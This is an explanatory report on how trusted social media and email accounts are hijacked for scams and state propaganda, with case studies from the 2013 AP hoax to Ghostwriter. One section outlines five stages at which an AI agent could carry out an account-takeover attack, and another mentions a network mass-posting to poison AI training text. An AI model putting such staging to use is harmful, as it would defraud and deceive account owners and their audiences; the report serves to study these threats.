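# Hijacked trusted accounts in influence operations and scams, and what AI agents change

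## How accounts are hijacked and what their trust is worth

Account takeover, or hijacking, means gaining control of a real person's or organisation's online account without permission. The hijacker can then post, send messages and ask for money in the owner's name. Most hijackers want money. In *Consequences of Connectivity*, Thomas, Li and colleagues (2014) detected almost 14 million hijacked accounts on Twitter (now X) over ten months of 2013, and 68% of them advertised weight-loss supplements, fake followers or schemes that harvest personal details for marketers.

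Other hijackers want people to believe something. In 2013, hijackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post a false report of explosions at the White House. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, describes a 2026 campaign on the social network Bluesky in *Russian influence operation hijacks Bluesky accounts to spread pro-Kremlin propaganda*. The Bluesky campaign was an influence operation, a coordinated attempt to change opinion or behaviour while hiding who is behind it. Both attacks depended on trusted accounts, which are accounts whose owner, history, audience or badge makes people more likely to believe what appears there.

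### Takeover and impersonation

Impersonation means posing as a person or organisation without controlling their account. One form is the lookalike profile, which copies a name, photograph and biography. Alharbi, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Social Media Identity Deception Detection*, give the example of Jessica Rychly, who kept control of her own account while a copy of her profile retweeted pornography and cryptocurrency advertisements. Another form is the cloned voice, AI-generated audio that sounds like a particular person. Impersonators also use real people's names. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, reported on a think tank whose supposed researchers included people who said they had no connection with it.

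A fake account doesn't have to imitate anyone. IFTAS's *Portal Kombat Activity Shifting to AT Protocol PDS Operations* (2026), an advisory for people who run servers that use the AT Protocol, the technology beneath Bluesky, reports that the Russian network Portal Kombat began registering accounts on such servers in November 2026. The network aimed to flood the text from which AI language models learn by publishing thousands of copies of the same post. Volume is enough for this, so nobody has to trust the accounts.

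Which defences can work depends on whether an account has been taken over or imitated. A stronger login protects the Associated Press's account but doesn't stop someone from creating a profile with a similar name. Alharbi and colleagues further divide takeovers into "compromised" accounts, which the owner can still enter, and "hijacked" accounts, where the attacker has locked the owner out. Thomas and colleagues use the two words interchangeably, as most people do. The difference matters mainly after the takeover, because an owner who can still log in can change the password at once.

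### Routes to a takeover

**Leaked passwords.** Thieves who break into one company's database get passwords that many customers also use elsewhere. Trying those passwords on other services is called credential stuffing. Li, Ranieri and colleagues (2017), in *Data breaches, phishing, or malware?*, found 1.9 billion breached usernames and passwords on criminal forums in one year. Working with Google, they could check the stolen passwords against Google accounts without logging in. For about 7% of people in the breaches, the exposed password was their current Google password.

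**Phishing.** A phisher tricks someone into giving up a password, code or access, often through a false login page. This works because a person in a hurry cannot easily tell the false page from the real one. Phishing reached far fewer people in the Google research, about 12.4 million, but a quarter of them had given away their current Google password. BreachExchange's *Phishing is a greater threat to users than keyloggers and third-party breaches* quotes the researchers as saying that hijackers were about 400 times more likely to succeed against a phishing victim than against a random user, and 10 times more likely against a breach victim. Part of the gap came from how well the hijackers could imitate the owner's usual device and login habits. Phishers also target particular people. Meduza's *Russia’s FSB hackers launch new phishing attacks on journalists* (2026) recounts how several journalists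 and politicians described attempts on their accounts in November 2026 by hackers believed to work with Russia's Federal Security Service.

Two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof such as a code besides the password, blocks someone who has only the password. It does not always stop a phisher, who can ask for the code as well. The consumer group Which? warns in *Scam alert* of fraudsters who pose as one of the victim's contacts to get it. A passkey prevents this because it is a cryptographic login stored on a device, and the owner cannot type it into a false site.

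**Theft of a logged-in session.** After a successful login, a website gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that keeps the owner logged in from page to page. A thief can copy the cookie using malicious software on the owner's computer. The website may then accept the thief's browser as the owner's without requiring a password or second proof of identity, because after login it relies on the cookie.

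**SIM swap.** Some services send login or recovery codes by text message, so an account's security depends partly on the phone company's staff. In a SIM swap, a criminal persuades or deceives the company into moving the victim's number to a SIM card the criminal controls, and then receives the victim's codes. Hijackers used a SIM swap in January 2024 to take over the X account of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The man who carried out the swap was sentenced to 14 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Alabama Man Sentenced in Hack of SEC X Account*.

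**Internal tools.** Platform employees need tools to repair and restrict customers' accounts, and anyone who gains access to those tools can bypass the owners, however careful they are with their passwords. In July 2020, callers claiming to be from Twitter's technology department deceived four employees, according to Cooley's account of the New York regulator's investigation. The callers sent staff to a fake login page for the company network. The attackers hijacked more than 100 prominent accounts, according to CyberScoop.

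**Weak recovery.** Account recovery lets a locked-out owner regain access through software or support staff. Because owners may have lost their usual proof of identity, it accepts other proof, and an attacker only has to pass whichever test is weaker. The most common substitute is control of an email address. Li and colleagues therefore treat a stolen email password as control of a person's whole online identity, because the thief can ask one service after another to send a reset link.

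**Connected apps.** Owners often let an outside app post for them, for example to schedule messages. The app keeps a token that lets it post without the password. One poorly secured app may hold tokens for thousands of accounts. In March 2017 an attacker exploited a flaw in an app called TwitterCounter to post from the accounts of Amnesty International and Forbes, among others. In the 2013 data, 70% of the spam from hijacked accounts came through more than 9,900 different apps. Thomas and colleagues could not tell whether the victims had approved those apps or the criminals had done so after breaking into the accounts another way.

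### What the hijacker gains, and for how long

Fake accounts are cheap. Alharbi and colleagues cite researchers who bought 1,000 automated Twitter accounts for $57, less than six cents each. A hijacker who goes to more trouble must be getting something that a fake account does not provide.

Hijacking an account gives the hijacker an existing audience. In the 2013 data, the median hijacked account had 100 followers, while half of the fake ones had fewer than 10. Famous accounts reach far more people. The SEC's had almost 600,000 followers when hijackers posted from it, according to Cyber Daily. Hijacked accounts also tend to be older. The median one in 2013 had existed for a year and a half before the researchers first recorded it, whereas half the fakes were less than a month old. Readers who scroll back see a history of ordinary posts, and a filter that looks for new accounts with few connections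 is unlikely to flag the account. Musulan, Xia and colleagues (2025) note in *Online Influence Campaigns* that older and verified accounts cost more on the market because platforms are less likely to catch them.

A check mark on X once meant that the company had confirmed the account owner's identity. Users can now pay for one, so it is weaker evidence of identity than many readers may assume. It still adds reach, because X gives paying users' posts priority.

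Personal contacts may be worth more than any of this to a scammer, because people open messages from friends. Thomas and colleagues found that a user's chance of being hijacked in a given attack rose from 0.1% when one of their contacts had been hijacked to 1% when 20 had, much as rumours and infections spread. They cautioned that friends also tend to use the same websites, so one leaked database could produce some of the same pattern.

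A disadvantage of hijacked accounts, for the hijacker, is that their owners notice. Spam appeared on only one day in 60% of the 2013 takeovers, and on fewer than five days in 90%. The thieves may have controlled the accounts for longer, because a thief can hold a password for months before using it. Among spam posts that somebody deleted, the median time to deletion was under an hour, though one in ten stayed up for more than three and a half days. These times exclude posts that nobody ever deleted.

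Some owners cannot notice that their accounts have been hijacked. In 2016, hijackers used more than 2,500 Twitter accounts with large followings to advertise adult dating sites, Motherboard reported from research by the security firm Symantec. One account belonged to David Carr, a *New York Times* journalist who had died the year before. Many of the accounts were old and barely active, and a researcher quoted by SC Magazine thought the hijackers had probably got in using passwords reused from a breached music service. Neglected accounts give hijackers more time, but their followers may have left too.

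Using a hijacked account also reduces its value. In the 2013 data, 57% of victims lost followers after a takeover, compared with 18% of random users, and 21% never tweeted again, compared with 3%. Some of the lost followers may have been other victims of fake-follower schemes who unfollowed them while cleaning up their own accounts.

### Counting views

Comparing one attack with another requires some common measure of reach. A simple one multiplies four numbers:

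*total views = accounts seized × posts per account × views per hour × hours live*

*Accounts seized* is the number of accounts the hijacker posts from, and *posts per account* is the average number of posts on each. *Views per hour* is the average number of times the platform shows each post to someone in an hour. *Hours live*, or time live, is how long a post stays visible before the owner or the platform removes it. If a hijacker posts once from each of 1,000 small accounts, and each post draws 20 views an hour and stays up for an hour, the total is 20,000 views. A single post from one large account reaches the same total if it draws 20,000 views in an hour.

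The third number, the hourly figure, has to be an average over the whole time the post was live, because attention fades quickly. In *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023) repeatedly recorded the view counts of about 22,000 tweets and found that views per second peaked on average 72 seconds after posting. In a second sample, of about 5,000 tweets, the median tweet got half of its first day's views within about 80 minutes. Removing a typical post after 80 minutes therefore prevents only about half of the first day's views, and leaving it up for a second day adds little. Multiplying an early hourly rate by two days would greatly overestimate the total.

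Averages also hide how widely views vary between posts. After roughly half an hour, tweets in the first sample had a mean of 46 views and a median of 7, because about one in 200 had passed 1,000. A hijacker with a hundred accounts might get most of their views from one of them. If the largest accounts also draw complaints soonest, multiplying the average audience by the average time live will overestimate total views.

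A view means only that a post appeared on a screen. The person may have scrolled past it, laughed at it or already seen it three times, so view counts can overstate how many people believed the claim. They can also understate it, because screenshots and news stories spread the claim to people who never see the original post.

### The stages an AI agent could take over

An AI agent is an AI model that plans a series of actions and carries them out with software tools, with little or no human direction. A system acts as an agent if it finds a victim's address, writes a phishing email, sends it and replies to the victim's response, but a chatbot that only drafts the email for a criminal to send does not.

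An attack on a trusted account has five stages at which such a system could replace human work:

1. choosing targets, by looking for accounts with a useful audience and poor protection;
2. gaining access, through one of the routes above;
3. writing in the owner's manner, with the owner's earlier posts as a model;
4. posting, perhaps from many accounts at once;
5. answering replies, including those from friends who ask whether the owner really wrote that.

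If AI agents reduced the work needed at the first two stages, attackers would seize more accounts. At the next two stages, agents would mostly save labour on each post. Convincing replies might delay anyone raising the alarm, and so make the hijack last longer. But views per hour still depend largely on whose account it is, because an agent does not bring an audience with it.

Not every stage needs AI, either. Ordinary scripts can try leaked passwords and post in bulk, and spammers in 2013 were already varying the wording of their templates to get past simple text filters. AI is more likely to help with work that used to need a person's judgement or command of a language. An impersonator can skip the second stage, so AI is useful for imitation even when no account has been seized. In January 2025, Musulan and colleagues judged that influence campaigns were most likely to use AI to generate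 content, which is part of the third stage.

### Kinds of evidence and their biases

Almost everything known about hijacking comes from cases that somebody noticed. People document a false announcement from a famous account within minutes, but they may never document a message sent from a dead man's account to a few old friends. Any average across known cases therefore overrepresents conspicuous hijackings.

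Court records are the most detailed source, with names, payments and messages that lawyers can contest. But they cover only people the police could identify and arrest, which leaves out most hackers who work for a hostile state. For those hackers, the public usually has only an attribution, which is a judgement, supported by evidence, of who carried out an operation. Some of that evidence often stays secret.

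Platforms can see logins, deletions and private complaints that outsiders cannot, but they choose what to publish about their own failures. The same is true of AI companies that report banning customers for running propaganda campaigns, and these companies also cannot see what those customers do with a competitor's model. Outside researchers have less reason to hide failures, but they also have less data. Thomas and colleagues received about 61% of tweets containing links, saw no private messages, and discarded any cluster with fewer than 2,000 users. Their method suits mass spam but would miss a careful attack on a single newsroom.

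Security firms sell protection against the threats they count, and the categories they use change. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reported that software flaws had overtaken stolen credentials as the most common first way into organisations' networks, for the first time in the 19 years that the telecoms company Verizon has published its breach report. Credential abuse had fallen to 13% of cases, but Security Point Break (2026) pointed out that some of the fall came from Verizon moving one kind of deception into a separate category. The figures also cover break-ins at organisations, so they provide little information about social media accounts.

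Victims' reports cover only the hacks that victims notice and choose to report. British police received 44,355 reports of account hacking in the year to March 2026, and reported losses rose 417%, to £6.3 million. The Record's *UK account-hack losses surge as new reporting system exposes hidden cases* explains that the country replaced its reporting service during the year and that 92% of the reports with a loss came in the second half, so the increase does not show a fivefold rise in attacks. A victim who loses money through a hijacked email account may also report the fraud without learning of the hack. Reports in which victims identified AI rose from 193 to 956 over the same period, according to Report Fraud's *City of London Police intelligence assessment highlights emerging fraud trends*. That number is even harder to interpret, because victims do not recognise a good voice clone as AI.

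Breach filings are the notices that companies must send to regulators about incidents serious enough to meet a legal threshold, and the affected company writes the description. Their counts can differ widely from police figures. Britain's data regulator recorded 452 breaches involving ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay, in the last nine months of 2025, while the police service received 323 ransomware reports in a full year. Incident registers collect cases from the press and from volunteers, so they over-represent the famous victims and new technology that journalists prefer to cover.

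Experiments avoid the problem of unnoticed cases because the researcher decides who sees which message and from whom, but they lack realism. Ethics rules forbid hijacking a real news agency's account to see who believes it, so participants usually judge invented posts on a screen, often knowing they are in a study and with no money or reputation at stake.

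## False announcements and scams from famous accounts

The effect of most hijackings is hard to measure because nobody records what readers believed. But hijackers of famous accounts have sometimes persuaded people to sell shares or send bitcoin, and those actions can be counted because stock exchanges log every trade and bitcoin payments appear on a public ledger.

### The Associated Press, April 2013

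Newspapers and broadcasters around the world republish reports from the Associated Press (AP), a US news agency. Its Twitter account had nearly 2 million followers in April 2013, according to Business Insurance's *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message*. On 23 April, the Syrian Electronic Army, a hacking group that supported Syria's then president, Bashar al-Assad, used the account to falsely report that there had been two explosions at the White House and that President Barack Obama was injured.

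The group got in by phishing. According to the indictment in *United States of America v. Ahmad 'Umar Agha and Firas Dardar* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, 2018), it emailed AP employees from a real UN refugee agency account that it had already broken into. At least one employee followed a link and typed a password into a site that the group controlled. The group then used those login details to enter AP's Twitter account, change its password and post the false report.

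The group exploited the trust that someone at AP had in the refugee agency, and then the trust that AP's followers had in AP. It used the same method elsewhere, years before AI models could write a convincing email. In March 2013 at least five employees of Human Rights Watch gave up their passwords, and the hijackers sent more than 6,000 further phishing messages from the organisation's email. In May the managers of The Onion, a satirical newspaper, warned staff about the group and told them to change their passwords. The hijackers sent an imitation of the warning from an employee's account and tricked at least two more people, one of whom had administrative access to the newspaper's accounts.

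Baldauf and Mollner (2016), in *Fast Traders Make a Quick Buck*, tracked the market's response to the false report second by second, using the price on the Toronto Stock Exchange of a fund that follows the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies. The table below combines their times with a Fortune (2013) analysis of high-speed trading, the Associated Press's own report (2013), and closing prices from Business Insider India's *STOCKS SURGE AFTER MID-DAY TWITTER HACK CRASH* (2013).

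| New York time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1:07:50 pm | The false report appears | Baldauf and Mollner |
| About 1:08:05 | The first high-speed trading firms react | Fortune |
| About 1:10 | The fund reaches its low, 0.95% below its price before the post | Baldauf and Mollner |
| 1:10:02 | An AP reporter tweets that readers should ignore the report | Baldauf and Mollner |
| 1:10:06 | A correspondent at the White House tweets that hackers seem to have AP's account | Baldauf and Mollner |
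| 1:12 | AP states that the report is false | Associated Press |
| Market close | The S&P 500 and the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, both finish 1.0% up on the day | Business Insider India |

The fund regained its earlier price about as quickly as it had lost it.

Reports differ on how long the post stayed up. ASIS International's *Hack of AP Twitter Account* (2013) cites the television channel CNBC's figure of four minutes. ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013) reported that Twitter suspended the account after 15 minutes and about 4,000 retweets. Both can be true if someone deleted the post before Twitter suspended the account. How long a false post stays up can matter less to a market than how soon a believable denial appears. In this case, the first correction appeared 2 minutes and 12 seconds after the false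 report, so the difference between the two figures mattered little to share prices.

Computers did some of the selling but probably did not start it. Trading firms could already buy software that fed tweets into their automated systems. But Eric Hunsader, who ran the market research firm Nanex, told Fortune that the high-speed firms took 15 seconds to react, whereas most trading programs respond to data within milliseconds. He concluded that people had probably made the first trades and that programs designed to follow the market then joined the selling. He inferred this from the timing, since nobody could see who had placed each order. If he is right, a false report can start a rapid fall in prices even when no program reacts to the report itself.

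The timing and pattern of the market moves after the AP post are unlikely to have been a coincidence. Investors in several markets behaved as people do when they fear an attack. The price of oil fell, and traders moved money into US government bonds. In Toronto, Baldauf and Mollner counted 489 securities that fell, 219 that rose and 1,405 that did not change. Banks tended to fall, while mining companies tended to rise. Share prices also fall suddenly for reasons unrelated to hackers, but two such falls noted in Risk Management Magazine's *Too Fast for the Market* (2013) each hit a single company. Google's shares dropped 3% in less than a second the day before the AP post, and Symantec's fell 11% in three seconds a few days after it.

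### What the $136 billion measures

Accounts of the hack often mention a loss of $136 billion, a figure that comes from Reuters. International Business Times explained that the companies in the S&P 500 were worth about $14.6 trillion and the index fell by 0.93%, or about $136 billion. WatersTechnology's *2013 Review* put the fall at $121 billion. The figure depends on which moments someone chooses as the start and bottom of the fall.

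The US Justice Department says the 30 companies in the Dow lost the $136 billion, which cannot be right. The Dow fell by 0.98%, so for a loss that large its companies would have had to be worth almost $14 trillion, nearly as much as the whole S&P 500.

A larger mistake is to treat a brief fall in market value as an equal loss to investors. A company's market value is its latest share price multiplied by its number of shares. Suppose a company has a billion shares priced at $100 each, and a frightened investor sells 1,000 of them at $99. The company's market value falls by $1 billion. If the price then returns to $100, the seller has lost $1,000, the buyer has gained $1,000, and everyone else owns what they owned a few minutes earlier.

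The $136 billion was therefore a fall in market value, not a sum that anyone paid or stole. Some investors did lose money to others, but the amount depends on how many shares they sold at the lower prices, which the fall in market value does not show. Hunsader described the usual harm from such brief crashes as "a lot of paper cuts". He thought high-speed traders had gained at the expense of slower ones, such as mutual funds, which pool many people's savings.

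Baldauf and Mollner measured one kind of gain, among traders who keep standing offers to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, and earn the difference. When bad news arrives, their offers to buy at the old price are too generous, and they have to cancel them before someone accepts. In the first seconds after the false report, brokerages with faster clients made relatively few trades at outdated prices, and they were then quicker to place offers at the new ones. The researchers estimated these brokerages' advantage over slower ones at 79 Canadian cents a second, or about 110 Canadian dollars over the 140 seconds they studied.

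That is a tiny amount beside $136 billion, but it covers only one way of trading on one exchange. The researchers also valued each trade at the price just before the first denial, because they were studying how traders respond to news in general. By that measure, someone who bought shares too early lost money, even if they kept the shares and recovered the loss minutes later. The estimate therefore shows who had the advantage while people believed the report, but gives little information about who had lost money by the end of the day.

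The group's other attacks caused lasting losses. Citing court filings, Markovic (2026) reported in *Assad regime hacker who caused $136 billion market drop sentenced* that a company supplying publishers with content and advertisements lost about $35,000 a day for around six months. This adds up to more than $6 million. An international charity lost $480,000, including about $250,000 for new network monitoring, and had to retrain more than 800 staff.

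### The case against the Syrian Electronic Army

The group claimed responsibility for the AP hijacking on its own Twitter feed the same day, Newsday reported. This claim is weak evidence, because a group that wants attention may take credit for someone else's work. Investigators had stronger evidence from the password reset. After the hijackers changed the password, Twitter sent the confirmation to an email address that Ahmad Umar Agha used, according to an FBI affidavit described by Matishak (2026) in *Syrian Electronic Army hacker gets prison time for attacks on Western targets*.

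Prosecutors charged Agha and Firas Dardar, another member, in 2014. Two years later the FBI offered $100,000 for information leading to their arrest and said it believed both were in Syria (US Department of Justice, *Computer Hacking Conspiracy Charges Unsealed Against Members of Syrian Electronic Army*). A grand jury indicted them in 2018. Agha entered US custody only in 2025, the year after rebels overthrew Assad, and the Justice Department has not given details of the arrest. Dardar is still a fugitive.

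On 29 October 2026, more than 13 years after the false report, a federal court in Virginia sentenced Agha to 42 months in prison. According to the US Department of Justice's *Syrian Man Sentenced for Wide-Ranging Hacking Conspiracy* (2026), Agha hacked about 47 news organisations, businesses, charities and government bodies as part of a conspiracy that ran from August 2011 to January 2014. The department says members of Assad's inner circle, including the commander of Syria's General Intelligence Directorate, led the conspiracy.

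The hijackers' goal in taking over the AP account is less certain. Markovic reported that Agha later told Business Insider the goal had been a steep fall in the Dow. But a hacker has reason to present a lucky result as a plan, and the indictment describes broader aims of spreading propaganda and punishing Assad's critics. Money also motivated at least one member. In a separate case, prosecutors accused Dardar of threatening to damage businesses' computers unless they paid, and of using the group's reputation to frighten at least one victim.

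### Twitter's staff tools, July 2020

The Syrian Electronic Army had to break into one organisation after another, but in July 2020 a few young hackers got into Twitter's internal tools, which let them take over accounts across the service.

The New York Department of Financial Services, which regulates cryptocurrency companies in the state, investigated because the hackers had seized accounts belonging to some of those companies. In its October 2020 report, the department explained why the phone calls to Twitter's staff worked. Employees were working from home because of the pandemic and often had trouble with the software that connected them to the company network, so an offer of help from the technology department seemed normal. Twitter required a second proof of identity, but some employees approved the request because they thought it came from their own login.

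The hackers began by selling access to accounts with short, desirable usernames. On 15 July they moved on to the accounts of famous people and companies, including those of Barack Obama, Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos, and posted promises to double any bitcoin readers sent. Twitter later said the hackers had targeted 130 accounts and posted from 45 of them. The scam continued for several hours, during which Twitter temporarily stopped many verified accounts from posting.

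The hackers received about $118,000 in bitcoin, or roughly $2,600 for each account from which they posted, which was very little for control over some of the best-known accounts in the world. More people believed the offer than this sum suggests, because cryptocurrency exchanges blocked attempted payments worth more than a million dollars. The takings were also low because many of the accounts' followers owned no bitcoin, and an offer of free money is a well-known kind of scam. The regulator warned that someone with the same access could have done much more harm by trying to manipulate markets or disrupt an election.

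Arrests came far sooner than in the AP case. *United States of America v. Nima Fazeli* (2020), a complaint in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, is dated 31 July, 16 days after the scam, and accuses Fazeli of computer intrusion. A Florida court later sentenced the main attacker, who was 17 at the time of the hack, to three years in prison. In 2023 a federal judge in New York sentenced Joseph O'Connor, a British man, to five years for his part in the hack and for other crimes.

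### The Securities and Exchange Commission, January 2024

In 2013 the SEC, which regulates US securities markets, looked into how the false report from AP's account had affected share prices. One of its commissioners described the inquiry to Reuters in an interview carried by Daily Maverick. Almost 11 years later, hijackers used the SEC's account to move a price.

In January 2024, investors were waiting for the SEC to decide whether exchanges could list funds that hold bitcoin. At 4:11 pm on 9 January, hijackers posted on the SEC's X account that the agency had approved the funds. The claim was easy to believe because many investors already expected approval. The SEC did approve the funds the next day.

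The hijackers took over the SEC's X account with a SIM swap. One man showed a forged identity card at a phone shop to get a SIM card for the phone number linked to the account, then passed the login codes to others, who paid him. The SEC later disclosed that X's support staff had switched off the account's two-factor authentication in July 2023, at the request of SEC employees who were having trouble logging in, and that it stayed off until after the hack. Text-message codes would not have helped against a SIM swap, but a physical security key would have been a separate obstacle.

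The first denial took longer than in the AP case. At 4:26 pm the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, announced on another account that hijackers had posted the message. Staff deleted the false post and published a correction on the SEC's account at 4:42 pm, so the post was live for about half an hour.

According to prosecutors, the price of bitcoin rose by more than $1,000 after the false announcement and fell by more than $2,000 after the correction. These moves were about 2% and 4% of the price at the time, roughly $47,000. Bitcoin often moves this much without a hack, so the evidence that the announcement and correction affected the price is mainly the timing. Unlike US shares in 2013, bitcoin ended up below its starting price. Some traders may have read the correction as a sign that approval was less likely than they had thought, but price data alone isn't enough to establish their reasons.

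As in the AP case, the change in bitcoin's total market value was much larger than the amount anyone gained or lost by trading. The man who carried out the SIM swap received the 14-month prison sentence. Prosecutors said his co-conspirators used the codes to enter the account and publish the post.

### Hijacked YouTube channels

The 2020 Twitter hackers offered to double people's bitcoin. Criminals have made the same offer for years on stolen YouTube channels, often in live video that seems to feature a celebrity.

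In October 2021, Google's Threat Analysis Group described how criminals obtained such channels. They wrote to the owners about possible advertising deals and tricked them into installing malicious software, which stole their login cookies. Many hijackers then renamed the channel after a technology company or cryptocurrency exchange. Stolen channels sold for $3 to $4,000, depending on the number of subscribers. Google said it had restored about 4,000 accounts.

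These attacks combine takeover with impersonation. The hijacker keeps the channel's subscribers but rebrands it as a familiar company. A viewer who doesn't know the original channel may see only the company's name and a large audience.

*Give and Take* (Liu, Kappos and colleagues, 2024) provides the best measurement of how much such scams earn. It combines data from Twitter and from YouTube and Twitch livestreams with payments on public cryptocurrency ledgers. It found about one victim for every 25,000 views of a scam livestream. Scammers took nearly $4.62 million from hundreds of victims during the period studied, so the average victim lost thousands of dollars. The total includes scams advertised on Twitter, so it is not a figure for hijacked YouTube channels alone.

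By these numbers, almost everyone who sees the stream sends nothing, but a few large payments can still make it profitable. This is partly why a channel with an existing audience is worth stealing.

AI has changed the videos used in these scams more than the offer they promote. Early scammers replayed genuine interviews with technology executives beside instructions for sending money. Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, sued YouTube in 2020 over scam videos that used his image. Later scammers used AI to fake videos of celebrities endorsing the payments. They no longer need to find suitable footage, and the fakes may persuade viewers who would have noticed that an old interview never mentioned the offer. But the scam already made money with real recordings, so it is impossible to tell from total takings how much the faked videos added. Measuring that would require comparing similar streams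 with and without faked video.

### Three cases from autumn 2026

Hijackers have recently used trusted accounts for ordinary scams, false news and open vandalism. Much less is known about these cases than about the older ones, partly because no court has examined the evidence.

On 19 October 2026, Hindustan Times' *Hyderabad airport's X account recovered after brief hacking, complaint filed* (2026) reported that posts promoting a cryptocurrency rewards programme had appeared on the X account of the airport in Hyderabad, India. Sources at the airport said that its technical staff had noticed immediately and recovered the account. "Immediately" could mean two minutes or half an hour, and the effect can't be estimated without a count of views or payments. Airports don't usually give investment advice, but the hijackers may have wanted the account's followers and official appearance, or they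 may have taken whatever account they could enter.

The attack on Ukrainska Pravda, a Ukrainian news site, relied more directly on the victim's reputation. During the night before Saturday 7 November 2026, some subscribers to its morning newsletter received an email about a terrorist attack in Kyiv that had not happened. Hackers had broken into the newsroom's account with an email distribution service, according to *Українську правду зламали* (Бондаренко, 2026). The editors disowned the message and asked readers not to share its contents or open the link at the end. The hackers may have wanted to spread fear in a country at war, or to use frightening news to get readers to click the link.

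How long a false message stays live is a poor measure for a newsletter, because a newsroom usually cannot remove an email from readers' inboxes the way a platform can remove a post for everyone. The newsroom has to send or publish a correction and hope the same people see it.

Four days later, attackers altered the website and X profile of Ukrinform, Ukraine's state news agency. They renamed the profile "ZELENET", added a pro-Russian slogan, and put an image of a Ukrainian flag marked with a cross on the website's front page. Ukrinform's director general said staff removed the image within minutes, according to EconoTimes' *Cyberattack Defaces Ukraine’s Ukrinform Website and Alters Its X Profile* (2026). He said this was about the fourth similar attack since he had taken the job, and that an earlier one had kept the site offline for several hours.

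The attackers made the hijacking obvious by changing Ukrinform's name and adding an enemy slogan. They may have wanted to humiliate the agency or to advertise the Telegram channel they linked on its front page, and neither aim required anyone to believe a false report.

The early reports on the two Ukrainian attacks do not identify the attackers or mention AI. A pro-Russian slogan is consistent with Russian involvement, but anyone can write one. The hackers could have used AI to write phishing messages or the false newsletter, and readers probably could not have told. The same is true of the Hyderabad scam, although its offer resembled others that criminals ran long before they had capable AI models. There is no public evidence that an AI agent helped to seize the account in any of the three cases.

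### How often a hijacking has an effect

The AP case shows that one false post from a trusted account can move share prices across a whole market in about two minutes. The false post in the SEC case very likely had a similar effect on bitcoin. The two cases are weak evidence of how likely the next hijacking is to do the same, because both became famous partly for their effects.

According to the 2018 indictment, the Syrian Electronic Army entered Twitter accounts belonging to 11 victims, including Reuters, *Time*, the *New York Post* and The Onion. The Justice Department's announcement of Agha's sentence mentions a stock market crash only for the attack on AP. One in 11 is not a reliable rate, since prosecutors chose which incidents to list and had no reason to look for smaller effects. Still, the record suggests that a well-known name is not enough to move the market. In August 2012 the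 group posted false news about the Syrian war from a Reuters account, which gave investors much less reason to sell US shares than an attack on the White House would have.

Market prices also reflect only some kinds of harm. A false report could frighten thousands of people in Kyiv without changing any price, and a scam could take one person's savings without any news coverage.

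## Stolen accounts in state propaganda campaigns

State propagandists usually want to change opinions, and those changes aren't recorded the way share prices and bitcoin payments are. Researchers and platforms instead count accounts, posts, views and removals, which measures the size of a campaign but not its effect on the people who saw it. Major political events followed the 2017 hijacking in Qatar, but it is hard to show that the hijacking caused them.

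### Qatar's state news agency, May 2017

Early on 24 May 2017, hackers published a fake speech by Qatar's emir, Sheikh Tamim bin Hamad Al Thani, on the website of the official Qatar News Agency. In it, he supposedly called Iran a regional power that nobody could ignore and doubted that Donald Trump would last long as US president. The hackers also took over the agency's Twitter account and announced, in the foreign minister's name, that Qatar was withdrawing its ambassadors from Saudi Arabia and several other Arab states. The speech appeared where people would expect to read the emir's words, and he had attended a military ceremony the day before, though according to Qatar he gave no speech there.

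Qatar's government announced within hours that hackers had broken into the agency, but broadcasters in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) went on reporting the remarks as genuine. A quick denial had been enough to reverse the fall in share prices in the AP case, but a denial helps only when the audience is willing to believe it.

On 5 June, 12 days after the hack, Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Bahrain and Egypt cut diplomatic relations with Qatar and closed their land, sea and air routes to it. The blockade lasted until January 2021.

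The hack looks more like a pretext for the blockade than a cause, because the quarrel was much older. Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Bahrain had withdrawn their ambassadors from Qatar for about eight months in 2014, partly over its support for the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement. The demands that the four governments listed in June 2017 also concerned years of policy. They asked Qatar to close the broadcaster Al Jazeera, shut a Turkish military base and reduce its ties with Iran, and Qatar could not have met these demands by proving that the speech was false. The main reason to think that the hack contributed is its timing, and it may have affected when the blockade began. The false remarks also gave hostile broadcasters something to discuss for days, which may have prepared their audiences for a break with a neighbour.

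The answer also depends on who was responsible. In July 2017 the Washington Post reported, citing unnamed US intelligence officials, that senior members of the UAE government had discussed the plan the day before the hack. The officials did not know whether the UAE had done the hacking itself or paid someone else. The UAE denied involvement. Qatar's interior ministry, helped by the FBI and Britain's National Crime Agency, also traced the attack to the UAE. Earlier press reports had pointed to Russian hackers, which fits the later account if someone hired them. No court has examined the evidence. If the Post's sources were right, one of the blockading governments arranged the provocation, so the false speech cannot be what turned that government against Qatar.

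### Ghostwriter

In Poland, hijackers used politicians' own accounts to embarrass them. Ghostwriter, a campaign named by the security firm FireEye in 2020, had spread anti-NATO stories in Poland, Lithuania and Latvia since at least 2017. Its operators at first relied on forged documents and false articles planted on real news sites. They later posted from Polish officials' social media accounts.

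In January 2021, for example, they used the Twitter account of Marek Suski, a member of parliament for the governing party, to publish revealing photographs of a woman. That June, hijackers used the Facebook account of Michał Dworczyk's wife to announce that someone had stolen his emails. Dworczyk ran the Polish prime minister's office, and a Telegram channel then published emails from his private inbox for months. Unlike the hijacked AP account, this one drew attention to stolen material, which could hold the public's interest for much longer than a single false post.

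Hackers usually got into the accounts by phishing. Polish officials said in June 2021 that the hackers had targeted at least 4,350 email addresses and that at least 500 users had responded to the messages. A small team can do this without AI, since it needs only a few convincing templates and a long list of addresses.

Governments and researchers disagreed about who was behind Ghostwriter. Poland's security services blamed Russian intelligence, and in September 2021 the European Union said that some member states associated the activity with the Russian state. Two months later Mandiant, formerly FireEye, pointed to Belarus. Technical evidence placed the hackers in Minsk, and their targets matched the Belarusian government's interests. Mandiant had high confidence that the hacking group worked with that government, but only moderate confidence that Belarus was at least partly responsible for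 the Ghostwriter propaganda, and it did not rule out Russian help. The people who steal passwords may work for a different organisation from those who write the false posts, so evidence about one group does not establish who the other is.

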